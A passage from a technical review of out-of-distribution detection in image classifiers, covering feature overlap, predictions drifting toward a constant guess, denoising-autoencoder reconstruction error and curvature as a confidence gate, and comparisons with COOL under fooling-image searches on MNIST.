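Saturation did no harm here, although the paper's caption calls it the dominant cause. The paper's figure of 0.7 for CIFAR-10's overlap must be a misprint for 10.7, which matches the density model's AUROC of 89.3% and is needed to give the mean of 7.4.

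On average, the networks lost more to overlap than to extrapolation, the reverse of what the usual picture of runaway confidence suggests. Three networks followed this pattern, but the ones trained on the two simple greyscale datasets lost more to extrapolation.

A network should give low confidence to ambiguous inputs, such as a smudged digit, as well as to unfamiliar ones. This overlap can make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. Pearce and colleagues cite a network trained on a mixture of ordinary and deliberately ambiguous digits, which detected clothing pictures with an AUROC of 84%, compared with about 94% for their own network trained on ordinary MNIST.

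The overlap column is less reliable because it is a remainder, so if the density model fits the features badly, its errors count as overlap. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) studied a related detector, which measures the distance from an input's features to the nearest class average, relative to how widely the training features spread (the Mahalanobis distance). Its Gaussian assumptions failed badly for many ImageNet networks. Rescaling every feature vector to length 1 lowered the average FPR@95 across 44 networks from 42.5% to 34.9%, so the features already contained separating information that the original detector had missed. Pearce and colleagues tuned their density model extensively, even using the OOD test results to do it, but 7.4 points is still best read as an upper estimate of overlap.

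Saturation can also matter to users even when it doesn't affect the ranking. Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, compare two CIFAR-100 images that a network classified with confidences of 1.0 and 0.998. It labelled the first correctly but ranked the true class of the second 27th. The logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits was 32.49 for the first image and 14.08 for the second. The response to the second image was clearly weaker in the logits, but the softmax reduced the gap to a confidence difference of 0.002.

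In their last experiment, Pearce and colleagues detected unfamiliar inputs almost perfectly, but the tests were very easy. They took a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it separately on satellite images, tissue slides, pets, flowers and bean leaves. Softmax confidence alone averaged an AUROC of 99.0%, and the density model reached essentially 100%. The OOD images for each network came from the other four datasets, so the tests involved distinctions as simple as telling flowers from satellite photographs. The datasets also changed along with the pretraining, so the improvement over ResNet-18 can't all be credited to pretraining.

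### Drifting towards the best constant guess

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, describe a similar effect that isn't limited to classifiers. As inputs grow stranger, a network's predictions tend to approach a single constant, close to the best guess that someone could make without seeing the input. Formally, it is the constant f that minimises the average training loss:

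f* = argmin_f (1/N) Σ_i L(f, y_i)

For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, the best constant prediction gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training data. With ten equally common classes, each gets 0.1, so a network whose output drifts towards this constant on unfamiliar inputs loses confidence. If 95% of the training images belong to one class, the constant gives that class 0.95, and the same drift could lead the network to confidently assign that label to every unfamiliar input.

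Kang and colleagues tested the idea on eight datasets of images and text. They used three training losses, one each for networks that predicted class probabilities, the rewards for different choices, or a number together with its uncertainty. The shifts between training and test data included added noise and blur, sketches in place of photographs, and skin images from other countries. To measure how much a test set differed from the training set, they trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart. The easier this was, the closer the network's predictions generally came to the best constant.

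The networks that predicted their own uncertainty predicted more of it on unfamiliar inputs, as they should if their predictions were approaching a constant with high uncertainty. This rules out the explanation that unfamiliar inputs just make every output smaller, because the predicted uncertainty would then have shrunk too.

Most of these inputs still had a correct label. For example, the correct label for a sketch of a dog is still "dog". The experiments therefore provide more evidence about distance from the training data than about unknown classes. The test on Amazon reviews by new users was also biased in the hypothesis's favour, because Kang and colleagues kept only the reviews that the network had misclassified, and networks tend to be less confident about those anyway.

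Kang and colleagues attribute the loss of confidence to a signal that weakens as it passes through the network. A trained layer responds strongly to only a few directions in the activations it receives. Activations from training images lie mostly along these directions, but activations from unfamiliar images align with them less, so the signal gets weaker at each layer. Eventually the bias terms, the constants added at each layer, determine most of the output. When the researchers replaced the signal entering a late layer with zero, the remaining constants produced nearly the best single prediction to use for every input.

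The same trends appeared in an ImageNet network tested on sketches and artistic renditions, and in networks with batch or layer normalisation. Layer normalisation fixes the length of a layer's activations, but the next layer's response can still shrink if those activations point in directions that its weights barely use.

The supporting theory covers a much simpler case, in which a deep ReLU network without biases is trained by infinitely small steps to separate two classes of inputs with length at most 1. Such training favours weight matrices that respond to very few directions, close to a single direction per layer in very deep and wide networks. Kang and colleagues prove that the final output is small if unfamiliar inputs have almost no component along that direction at even one layer, but they don't prove that unfamiliar inputs will meet this condition. A separate result shows that in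 networks whose only bias is in the final layer, the bias depends only on the labels of the training points closest to the boundary. This bias matches the best constant guess if those labels occur in the same proportions as in the full training set.

Designers can use this drift by choosing a loss for which the best constant prediction leads to a cautious action. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict rewards of +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, a blind guess earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average, so the best constant prediction favours abstaining. These networks abstained more often as the images became less like the training data, while an ordinary classifier almost never abstained. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the ordinary classifier had no confidence threshold below which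 to abstain.

### How this fits with the scaling theorem

Each linear piece of a ReLU network has the formula Vx + c. The scaling theorem covers the case where the input x is scaled up until Vx outgrows the constants c. Kang and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which the network's response to a strange image of ordinary brightness may be so weak that the constants matter more. The limit on input length in their theory is essential, because doubling the input to a ReLU network without biases exactly doubles its output.

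Analysing the features by length and angle leads to the same conclusion. Most natural kinds of unfamiliarity shorten the features or turn them away from the class directions, which lowers confidence. Scaling an image up lengthens its features and, at large scales, hardly changes their direction. Suppose, in the earlier example with ten evenly spread classes, that an unfamiliar image has features of length 1, a largest cosine of 0.3, and equal cosines for the other nine classes. The confidence is 0.13, just above the minimum of 0.10. If scaling makes the features 30 times longer without turning them, the same faint resemblance to one class produces a confidence of 0.9996.

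This also explains why two-dimensional plots of runaway confidence are a poor guide to how networks behave on photographs. With two inputs, the obvious way to leave the training data is to move outwards, which magnifies the features. An image has thousands of pixels, so it can differ from the training data in many ways that the filters barely respond to. Pearce and colleagues also ask whether a digit with brighter pixels should count as out-of-distribution (OOD).

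Rocha and colleagues found that their small networks' outputs kept growing linearly outside the training range, but they accept that networks with high-dimensional inputs often settle on a constant output instead. They consider this more dangerous in some respects, because people are less likely to question a plausible middling number than an absurd one. This is a fair worry for networks that predict quantities, but for a classifier with balanced classes, the constant is a nearly even spread of probabilities, which is easy to flag.

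### Do these accounts hold for large pretrained models?

More accurate networks tend to lose more confidence on unfamiliar images. In *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) tested 525 pretrained ImageNet classifiers on images from classes missing from their training data. More accurate classifiers tended to be better at detecting these images, and a subset of vision transformers did best.

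Müller and Hein tested 44 networks on five OOD collections, using plain softmax confidence. At the usual threshold, the networks wrongly accepted 52.7% of the images on average, ranging from 27.0% for the best to 72.0% for the worst. Ten of the architectures appear both with and without pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with many more classes, and nine of the ten did better with it. For one large network, ConvNeXtV2-L, the rate fell from 58.6% to 35.0%. This supports Pearce and colleagues' hope that pretraining would help, in harder tests than their own. Some of the gain may come from ImageNet-21k containing the kinds of object that the tests treat as unfamiliar.

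According to Müller and Hein, the idea that unfamiliar images have short feature vectors does "not hold generally", and the evidence for it came mostly from simple networks trained for a very long time. In the large network they examined most closely, many OOD images did have short vectors, but vector length also varied strongly between and within the familiar classes, so a short vector could come from an ordinary photograph of a class that always produces short ones. Plain black or single-colour images, which contain almost nothing for a filter to match, often produce short vectors, as both accounts predict.

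*Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) tested ImageNet models on unusual combinations of features, using microscopy images and rangoli, which are decorative South Asian floor patterns. Activations varied much more within each group than within a familiar class, and the models spread the images over many unrelated labels. This scatter is compatible with Kang and colleagues' account, because small differences could still decide the top label if every output were close to the same constant. However, the variation in labels and activations doesn't show that the models lost confidence, since a model can scatter its labels while being confident in each.

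Tabular foundation models match the constant guess more closely. These are pretrained transformers that read a table of labelled examples along with a new row and predict that row's label without further training. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) proves that such a model gives the same prediction for all sufficiently strange rows, assuming that its attention on those rows spreads almost evenly over the examples instead of favouring similar ones. The proof depends heavily on this assumption. It also does not show whether the shared prediction is cautious, so the model could be wrong about every strange row with the same high confidence.

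### Which unfamiliar inputs still get confident labels?

Inputs built by optimisation are the clearest exception. Kang and colleagues altered MNIST digits with a standard adversarial attack, which changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss. The altered digits were easy to tell from the originals, but the network's predictions moved further from the constant guess, and its activations were larger at every layer. Both accounts rely on strange inputs missing the directions that a network responds to, and an optimiser can change an input to match those directions. Evolution did something similar in producing the starfish image.

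An unfamiliar input can also enlarge a network's activations if it happens to resemble a feature the network has learned. Kang and colleagues trained networks to estimate age from photographs of faces. Blurring the faces moved the predictions towards a constant value, but adding impulse noise, which scatters random specks, enlarged the activations and raised the predicted ages. The team suspects that the networks had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

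Overlap with a training class also occurs beyond near-OOD images (those that resemble the training data). Pearce and colleagues trained a network on three kinds of clothing, including ankle boots, and showed it handwritten digits. The network consistently labelled the digits as boots with high confidence, although the two look nothing alike to a person.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that networks should be expected to mistake some unfamiliar inputs for familiar ones, because nothing in training on a few classes makes a network learn features that only matter for others. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10's aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. Telling cats from vehicles doesn't require features that separate cats from dogs, and the network's features for the two animals largely overlapped. Detecting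 the dogs by Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of 0.537, hardly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Networks trained on all of ImageNet have similar gaps. Li and colleagues found that every confidence score they tried was close to chance at telling photographs of striped textures from ImageNet photographs, perhaps because stripes help to identify animals such as zebras. Class ambiguity is also still a problem, because many ImageNet photographs show several objects and a network's confidence in any one label is rightly low. Confidence scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from outside the 1,000 classes, with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

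To measure overlap more directly, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle" for each network, a linear classifier trained on the features of both familiar and OOD images. Even with DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a very large vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than 5 points below perfect. They call this error irreducible, but that is true only for a linear classifier, since a curved boundary might separate some of the remaining images.

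Practical detectors did considerably worse than the oracle, in large part because they gave weight to many feature directions irrelevant to the images they had to detect. When Li and colleagues used the OOD images to choose the relevant directions, AUROC for the Mahalanobis distance rose by an average of over 10 points across four ImageNet networks. Choosing the directions for one OOD collection made detection worse on others, so nobody can choose them in advance. This is further evidence that a density model's errors overstate the true overlap.

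Some apparent failures also come from errors in the benchmark. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) examined a benchmark whose OOD set included a class the classifier had been trained on. The classifier was right to be confident about those inputs, but that confidence lowered its score. Correcting the benchmark raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911.

The features of familiar and unfamiliar inputs still overlap after all such corrections, though the overlap shrinks slowly as models grow. If a dog and a cat produce the same features, they also produce the same logits and the same confidence, so no formula applied to the features can separate them. Detecting such cases requires information from the image that the classifier discarded.

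## How can a denoising autoencoder tell where the training data lie?

A denoising autoencoder can't discard details of an image as freely as a classifier, because its output is a whole image. If a dog and a cat produce exactly the same internal features in an autoencoder trained on cats, it returns the same picture for both, but that picture is probably closer to the cat. The reconstruction error, which is the distance between an input and the autoencoder's output, can therefore differ between two inputs that a classifier can't tell apart.

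The reconstruction error is also precisely related to how steeply the probability density of the training data changes, not to how high the density is. This causes a problem in the gaps between groups of data.

### Training on damaged copies

An autoencoder has an encoder that turns the input into a list of numbers and a decoder that turns the list back into an input. If the list is long enough, the network can copy every input perfectly and learn nothing about the data. In *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*, Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008) prevented this by setting a fixed share of each input's pixels, chosen at random, to zero and training the network to return the original. A copy of the damaged input would still have the blanks, so the network has to fill them in using regularities in the training images, such as the way pen strokes continue.

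Vincent and colleagues were looking for better starting weights for deep classifiers, not a way to detect strange inputs, but they also described geometrically what the network learns. In their picture, realistic images lie near a curved surface in the space of all possible pixel values, and damaging an image usually pushes it off that surface. The network learns to move the image back, which takes a bigger step when the image is farther from the surface.

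Spigler also used Gaussian noise to damage the inputs, and the mathematics is simplest in this case. The network receives an input with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation s added to every coordinate, and is trained to minimise the squared distance between its output and the clean original.

### Why the best denoiser returns an average

Suppose the data consist of two equally common numbers, +1 and −1, and the noise level is s = 0.5. A noisy value of 0.2 could have come from +1 with noise of −0.8, or from −1 with noise of +1.2. Under the Gaussian formula, noise of −0.8 is about five times as likely as noise of +1.2, so the clean value was +1 with probability 0.83.

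If the denoiser returns r, its expected squared error is 0.83(r − 1)² + 0.17(r + 1)². This is smallest at r = 0.83 − 0.17 = 0.66, the average of the two possible clean values weighted by their probabilities. The same holds for any data because, given the noisy input, the expected squared error is the variance of the clean input plus the squared distance from r to the clean input's mean. Only the distance depends on r, so the best denoiser returns that mean.

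For the two-point data, the formula for that average simplifies to

r(x) = tanh(x / s²) = tanh(4x)

This is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to +1. At x = 1 it returns 0.9993, an error of 0.0007. At x = 10 it returns 1 to many decimal places, an error of 9.

The ideal denoiser outputs an average of clean inputs, which can't lie outside the smallest convex region containing them. Its error is therefore at least the distance from the input to that region, and grows without limit as the input moves away. A large error can thus signal that an input is far from the training data, a signal that a ReLU classifier lacks. Inside the region, which includes all the gaps between training examples, this lower bound is zero, so the error there may be small even for inputs unlike any training example.

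### From the average to the slope of the density

Adding noise to the data blurs their probability density. Each clean point u, with probability P(u), becomes a Gaussian bump g(x − u) of width s, and the bumps add up to the density of the noisy data:

p_s(x) = Σ_u P(u) g(x − u)

In the example, p_s has two peaks, very close to +1 and −1, and a dip at 0. Differentiating a Gaussian bump multiplies it by (u − x)/s², so the gradient is

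∇p_s(x) = (1/s²) Σ_u (u − x) P(u) g(x − u)

Now divide both sides by p_s(x). By Bayes' rule, P(u) g(x − u) / p_s(x) is the probability that the clean input was u, given that the noisy one is x. The sum becomes the average clean input minus x, which is r(x) − x. The left side becomes the gradient of the logarithm of p_s. Multiplying by s² gives

r(x) − x = s² ∇ log p_s(x)

*Solving Linear Inverse Problems Using the Prior Implicit in a Denoiser* (Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli, 2020) gives the same derivation for continuous data, with an integral in place of the sum. The best denoiser moves an input in the direction in which the log-density rises fastest, by a distance equal to the slope times s². For the two-point data, log p_s(x) is −2x² + log cosh(4x) plus a constant. Its slope is 4(tanh(4x) − x), and multiplying by s² = 0.25 gives tanh(4x) − x, which is the change the best denoiser makes to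 x.

This is useful because estimating the density itself is hard for images. A density must add up to one over all possible images, and calculating the total needed to scale it is usually impractical. That total is a constant factor, so it doesn't affect the gradient of the log density, which a network can learn by ordinary denoising.

The identity is much older than denoising autoencoders. *A noise-corrected Langevin algorithm and sampling by half-denoising* (Hyvärinen, 2024) reports that the statistician Herbert Robbins credited it to Maurice Tweedie in 1956, and that Miyasawa published it independently in 1961. In 2011 Pascal Vincent connected it to neural networks by showing that training a suitably built autoencoder to remove Gaussian noise is equivalent to fitting the gradient of the noisy data's log-density. *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*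 (Alain and Bengio, 2012) then showed that for small noise the result doesn't depend on how the autoencoder is built, provided it is flexible enough and has enough data. Current detectors still rely on the identity, including the one in *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026), which is built from a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise.

### What holds for a real network?

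For the ideal denoiser, the identity is exact at every noise level, but it describes the density of the *noisy* data. It describes the clean data only as s goes to 0. Alain and Bengio proved that (r(x) − x)/s² then approaches the gradient of the clean log-density wherever that density is smooth and above zero. The two-point data don't meet this condition, because all their probability is at +1 and −1. As s shrinks, r(0.5) approaches 1, so r(0.5) − 0.5 approaches 0.5, and dividing it by s² gives a number that grows without limit.

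An advantage of the blurred density for detecting unfamiliar inputs is that it is above zero everywhere, so it has a slope even where there are no clean data. However, blurring removes details smaller than the noise. With s above 1, for example, the two peaks merge into one at the empty midpoint.

A trained network may also differ greatly from the ideal denoiser. Its training loss counts errors only at the noisy points generated during training. Reaching x = 10 from +1 would take noise of 18 standard deviations, which has a probability below 10⁻⁷⁰. No training run will include such a point, so the output there depends on the network's architecture and on how it extends what it learned elsewhere.

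A ReLU autoencoder's reconstruction error need not grow with distance from the training data. Far enough out, its output for a one-dimensional input x is vx + c, where v and c are constants. If v = 0, the error grows with distance, as the ideal denoiser's does, but if v = 1, it stays at |c|. Networks with either slope can have practically the same training loss.

Alain and Bengio saw good and bad behaviour on two-dimensional data arranged in a spiral. They trained an autoencoder with 1,000 hidden units on 10,000 points, using noise of 0.01. When they drew r(x) − x as a field of arrows, the arrows pointed towards the nearest part of the spiral. However, they trained the network several times and showed the two most visually appealing results.

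Another autoencoder gave accurate arrows near the spiral but very wrong ones farther away, because the noise had been too small to put enough training examples there. The arrows in such a region can lead to a stable point where there are no data. The denoiser reconstructs an input at that point with zero error, as if the point were a peak of the density. Training with enough examples corrupted by larger noise usually removed the problem.

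*Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution* (2019) describes the same weakness in networks trained to estimate the gradient directly. In its example, the estimates were reliable only near the peaks, because there were too few samples elsewhere. Adding more noise trains the network over a larger region but also blurs the boundary of the data. The theory for clean data favours small noise, but Spigler found that larger noise worked best in practice.

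### Why the error is zero at an empty midpoint

In the two-point example, the ideal denoiser returns tanh(0) = 0 for an input of 0, so the reconstruction error is zero even though there are no data at 0. The noisy value is equally likely to have come from +1 or −1, and the average of the two is also 0.

The identity explains why. The error is proportional to the slope of the log-density, which is zero at the bottom of a dip as well as at the top of a peak. Alain and Bengio used this to argue against an earlier interpretation that treated reconstruction error as an energy, low where data are common and high where they are rare. Along a path between two groups of data, the arrows first point back towards one group and later forwards to the other, so they have to change direction somewhere in between. In the spiral experiment, the error was low halfway between neighbouring arms. *From Modes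 to Memories* (2026) proves in general that the inputs an ideal denoiser leaves unchanged are exactly the points where the blurred density has zero slope.

These false matches cover little space in the example. Near the midpoint at 0, the error grows by about 3 for every unit the input moves, compared with 1 near the data, so the interval of inputs with a small error is about a third as wide around 0 as around +1. A random input is unlikely to land in that interval, though a search could find it.

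Feeding a denoiser's output back into it repeatedly distinguishes a dip in density from a peak. Starting from 0.1, the outputs are 0.38, 0.91 and 0.999, so the input moves away from the midpoint and settles near +1. *Video prediction using score-based conditional density estimation* (2024) also finds that two data points are stable and the point between them is unstable, using a denoiser that has to estimate the noise level itself.

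The denoiser's derivative contains this information, so there is no need to run it repeatedly. Differentiating the identity gives

r′(x) − 1 = s² × (second derivative of log p_s at x)

At the midpoint, r′ is 4, so r′ − 1 = 3. This is positive, so the log-density curves upwards, as at a minimum. At x = 1, r′ − 1 is −0.99, so the log-density curves downwards, as at a peak. With many coordinates, the derivative becomes the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each output coordinate with respect to each input coordinate. Subtracting the identity matrix from the Jacobian gives s² times the matrix of second derivatives of the log-density.

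The Jacobian also measures how uncertain the clean input is. *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023) derives both this relation and the one for the gradient. In one dimension, r′(x) is the variance of the clean value given the noisy value, divided by s². At the midpoint, the clean value is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so its variance is 1 and r′(0) = 1/0.25 = 4.

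### How the gate works

Spigler combined the error and the curvature in a gate, a number c(x) between 0 and 1:

c(x) = exp(−(α/D) ‖r(x) − x‖) × Γ(x)

D is the number of input coordinates, and α sets how quickly the gate closes as the error grows. The curvature penalty Γ depends on the average of the Jacobian's diagonal entries minus one:

γ(x) = (1/D) Σ_i (∂r_i/∂x_i − 1)

If γ is zero or negative, Γ = 1 and there is no penalty. If γ is positive, Γ = exp(−βγ), where β sets the strength of the penalty. The table applies the gate to the two-point example with α = 20 and β = 5.

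| Input x | Reconstruction error | γ | Error factor | Curvature penalty Γ | Gate c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0007 | −0.99 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | −0.72 | 0.00009 | 1 | 0.00009 |
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0.0000003 | 0.0000003 |
| 10 | 9 | −1 | 10⁻⁷⁸ | 1 | 10⁻⁷⁸ |

At the midpoint the error factor alone would leave the gate fully open. The penalty of exp(−15) closes it.

The classifier's final output for each class is the softmax probability multiplied by the gate c(x). If the softmax gives two classes 0.95 and 0.05 and the gate is 0.2, the outputs are 0.19 and 0.01. These add up to 0.2, and one can treat the missing 0.8 as the probability of an implicit "reject" option. The gate never changes which class scores highest, but it lets every class score low at once, which softmax alone can't do. It also needs no examples of foreign inputs. Spigler cautions that the gate wasn't designed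 as a probability estimate, so 0.8 doesn't mean an 80% chance that the input is foreign.

In the experiments, the classifier and the autoencoder shared an encoder. The decoder learned to rebuild the image from the classifier's top hidden layer. Spigler notes that the method would also work with a separate autoencoder or with a classifier that isn't a neural network.

### What changes with many dimensions

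Dividing by D makes the gate reduce confidence much less on images. For the MNIST digits, D is 784, and Spigler used α = 20 in the tests with a 90% confidence threshold. Two images with pixel values between 0 and 1 can differ by at most √784 = 28. If the reconstruction also stays in that range, the error factor can't fall below exp(−20 × 28/784), or 0.49, however poor the reconstruction is. A factor that low is still enough to bring a confident prediction below the 90% threshold, which is what these tests measured.

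Averaging the curvature over all the coordinates creates a more basic problem. Put the two data points in a space with D coordinates, at +1 and −1 on the first axis and at 0 on all the others. At the midpoint, the first coordinate still contributes 3 to the sum. Each of the others contributes −1, because the ideal denoiser always returns 0 for it. The average is

γ = (3 − (D − 1)) / D = (4 − D) / D

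With β = 5, the penalty is exp(−5), or 0.007, in two dimensions and 0.19 in three. In four or more dimensions, γ is not positive and the penalty disappears. The midpoint is now a saddle, a minimum along one axis and a maximum along all the others. The reconstruction error is still zero, so the gate accepts the midpoint completely.

For two data points a distance 2a apart, the penalty remains only if a²/s² is greater than D. With MNIST's 784 pixels (D = 784) and noise of s = 0.2, the two images must be more than 11.2 apart, which is equivalent to changing about 125 pixels from fully black to fully white. Real training data are less extreme than two isolated points. In directions along which the training images vary smoothly, the ideal denoiser makes little change and the contribution is close to 0 instead of −1. But averaging over all directions can still obscure a few in which the density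 has a minimum.

One could instead check whether the log-density curves upwards in any direction. *From Modes to Memories* shows that a point the denoiser leaves unchanged is a stable peak only if every eigenvalue of the Jacobian there is below 1, and the saddle has an eigenvalue of 4. This test would be difficult to apply to genuine images, though, because the eigenvalues are already close to 1 along the directions in which the images vary, and a small error in the trained network could push one above 1.

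Spigler acknowledges that even the averaged penalty can wrongly reduce confidence in valid inputs. Whether to include the penalty depends on whether accepting an unfamiliar input is a worse mistake than rejecting a familiar one.

### Three rings in the plane

Spigler demonstrated the gate on two-dimensional points. Each of the three classes was a uniform ring with an inner radius of 0.6 and a thickness of 0.1. The rings were centred at (−1, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1), so they didn't touch. The autoencoder had two hidden layers of 200 units, with a three-class classifier attached to the top hidden layer. It was trained for 50,000 steps of 64 points each, with noise of 0.2, twice the thickness of a ring. The gate used α = 40 and β = 5, so α/D was 20, as in the table above.

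Without the gate, the classifier gave every point in the plane one of the three labels, including points in the corner with no ring and points in the holes. With the gate, high confidence was largely confined to the rings. Spigler's plots show the effects of the error factor and the curvature penalty separately.

The holes are a good test of the penalty because a false match there can do more harm than in the earlier example. At the midpoint between +1 and −1, an ordinary classifier would give the two classes about equal probability, but points of a single class surround the centre of a ring, so the classifier may label it confidently. By symmetry, an ideal denoiser returns the centre unchanged, so the error factor is 1. But the density is at a minimum there in both directions, and for noise of 0.2, γ is roughly 4, which makes the penalty about 10⁻⁹.

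The demonstration shows that a trained network can learn the gradient and the curvature accurately enough for them to be useful, but the conditions were favourable. Training used about 3.2 million noisy points in a small part of the plane. Some landed even at the centre of each hole, because it is only three standard deviations of noise from the ring. No training set can cover the gaps between 784-pixel images this thoroughly.

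## Did adding a denoising autoencoder stop classifiers being fooled?

Spigler also tested the gate on MNIST digits, mainly by searching for fooling inputs. In the main test, the search never fooled the gated classifier, but it wasn't designed to get past the gate. When Spigler changed the search to do so, it succeeded in 1% of attempts.

### The classifiers

Spigler built every classifier on the same convolutional network. The network had two layers of 5×5 filters (32 in the first, 64 in the second), each followed by pooling, then 400 ReLU units and a softmax over the ten digits. One classifier used this network unchanged, and another replaced the output layer with COOL, a rival defence described below. The gated classifier kept the softmax and added a decoder that rebuilt the image from the 400 hidden units.

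Training adds a reconstruction loss to the usual cross-entropy loss, so the 400 shared activations have to keep enough detail to redraw a digit as well as identify it. In the main version, the decoder reuses the encoder's weights in reverse, so the network has 1.31 million parameters, the same as the plain network. A version with separate decoder weights has 2.62 million. Training also adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the images.

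Sharing the encoder reduced accuracy somewhat even before the gate had any effect. The plain network mislabelled 0.65% of test digits, compared with 1.02% for the main gated version and 0.86% for the one with separate weights.

### How COOL works

Kardan and Stanley proposed the competitive overcomplete output layer (COOL) in *Fitted Learning* (2016) as a way to limit overgeneralisation without modelling the data separately. They also published it as *Mitigating Fooling With Competitive Overcomplete Output Layer Neural Networks* (2017).

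Each class gets ω output units instead of one, and a single softmax covers all the units of all the classes. In training, each unit of the correct class has a target of 1/ω, and every other unit has a target of zero. At test time, the network multiplies the outputs of each class's units:

score of class k = ω^ω × p_k1 × p_k2 × … × p_kω

The product is largest when the units share the probability equally, and the factor ω^ω scales that maximum to 1.

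Spigler used ten output units per class (ω = 10). If each unit outputs 0.1, the class's score is 1. If five units output 0.15 and the other five output 0.05, the outputs still sum to 1, but the score drops to 0.24. COOL therefore gives a class a high score only when its units produce similar outputs.

Training pushes a class's units to agree on the training data, but nothing keeps them in agreement elsewhere. They start from different random weights, and they compete because a softmax can raise one unit's output only by lowering others. When Kardan and Stanley trained networks on points from two concentric circles, COOL was confident only near the circles, whereas an ordinary network extended the outer circle's class outwards without limit. Their plots also suggest that COOL works less well in deeper networks, since one with five hidden layers sometimes gave confident labels to regions with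 no training data.

Hein and colleagues' scaling theorem implies that a COOL network gives every class a score near zero far out along almost any ray, as long as no two output units have identical weights in the outer regions. Far enough out, one output unit of a ReLU network takes nearly all the softmax probability. The other units go to zero, including the other nine in the same class, so the product that gives each class its score does too. The theorem doesn't show what happens to images with ordinary pixel values.

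COOL also lowers confidence on genuine inputs. If a class's units have equal probabilities that sum to 0.95, the score is 0.95^10, or 0.60. The sum has to exceed 0.999 for the score to exceed 0.99. Kardan and Stanley include an exponent called the softness parameter that can undo this shrinkage, but they left it at 1 in their experiments.

On MNIST, with a threshold of 99%, an ordinary network was fooled in every trial, after fewer than 13 updates on average. COOL was fooled in 47% of trials, and it took more than 5,000 updates on average. The two networks were about equally accurate.

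Kardan and Stanley also devised a test that uses only real digits. They divided MNIST into five pairs of digits, trained a separate network on each pair, and joined the ten outputs into one classifier. To label a 7 correctly, the network trained on 6s and 7s has to outscore four networks trained without any 7s, so overgeneralisation lowers the combined accuracy. Ordinary convolutional networks scored 79.4% on test digits and COOL scored 87.6%. Adding the units' outputs instead of multiplying them gave 82.1%, so the agreement requirement accounts for most of the gain. On CIFAR-10 photographs, COOL scored 47.1%, slightly below the ordinary networks' 48.6%.

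### Two hundred attempts on each classifier

Spigler searched for fooling inputs using Kardan and Stanley's method. The generator network is a single layer with 784 inputs, which receive fixed random values, and 784 sigmoid outputs, one for each pixel. Sigmoid outputs lie between 0 and 1, so every image is valid. Spigler made 200 attempts to fool each classifier.

The accuracies in the table count only labels that are correct and above the threshold.

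| Classifier | Accuracy at 90% | Fooled at 90% | Accuracy at 99% | Fooled at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 99.23% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| COOL | 98.1% | 34.5% | 93.54% | 4.5% |
| Gated | 98.11% | 0% | 96.8% | 0% |

At the 90% threshold, COOL and the gated classifier accept and correctly label almost the same share of genuine digits, so rejecting more genuine digits doesn't explain why the gated classifier is fooled less often. Its thresholded accuracy is about 1.1 percentage points lower than the plain network's at the 90% threshold and 2.2 points lower at 99%. The version with separate decoder weights had a thresholded accuracy of 98.41% at the 90% threshold, and the search never fooled it at that threshold either.

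Spigler's 4.5% for COOL is far below the 47% that Kardan and Stanley measured at the same threshold. To find out why, Spigler repeated the test with sigmoid units, as in the original study, instead of ReLUs. Spigler also ran a test with the search's learning rate 100 times higher. In the last test, the search targeted the final scores, after the gate or COOL's multiplication.

| Test on MNIST | Threshold | Plain network fooled | COOL fooled | Gated fooled |
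|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid units | 99% | 91% | 95.5% | 0% |
| Faster search | 90% | 100% | 56.5% | 0% |
| Search targets the final score | 99% | not applicable | 0% | 1% |

COOL's fooling rate at the 99% threshold was 4.5%, 47% or 95.5%, depending on the activation function and other details of the set-up. Spigler attributes most of the difference between the two studies to the activation function, but the sigmoid result is almost 50 points higher than the original, so something else must matter too. A fooling rate measured on one network with one search is weak evidence of how well a defence will work on another. The gated classifier's zero rates are more consistent, but they all come from searches that ignored the gate.

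### What happened when the search took the gate into account?

In the main test, the search raised the softmax probability y_k of the chosen digit, which the classifier computes before applying the gate. But an attempt succeeded only if the *gated* output passed the threshold. The search therefore did not use the reconstruction error and could reduce it only by accident.

Images that look like noise are unlikely to reach the 0.9 threshold. Suppose every pixel is an independent random value between 0 and 1, and the autoencoder returns uniform mid-grey, which is the best constant guess. The reconstruction error is then about √(784/12), or 8.1. With α = 20, this lowers the gate to 0.81, so the output can't reach 0.9 however high the softmax value is. The softmax itself may have been just as easy to fool as the plain network's. Spigler doesn't report how often the search raised it above the threshold,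 so it isn't clear whether joint training with a decoder made the classifier itself any harder to fool.

Spigler acknowledges that attacking the ungated output favours systems that compute their confidence in more complicated ways. An attack on the gated output c(x)y_k minimises a different loss:

−log(c(x) y_k) = −log y_k + (α/D) ‖r(x) − x‖ − log Γ(x)

The search now favours images that the autoencoder reconstructs well. At the 99% threshold, it fooled the gated classifier in 1% of trials, after 5,471 updates on average, and never fooled COOL.

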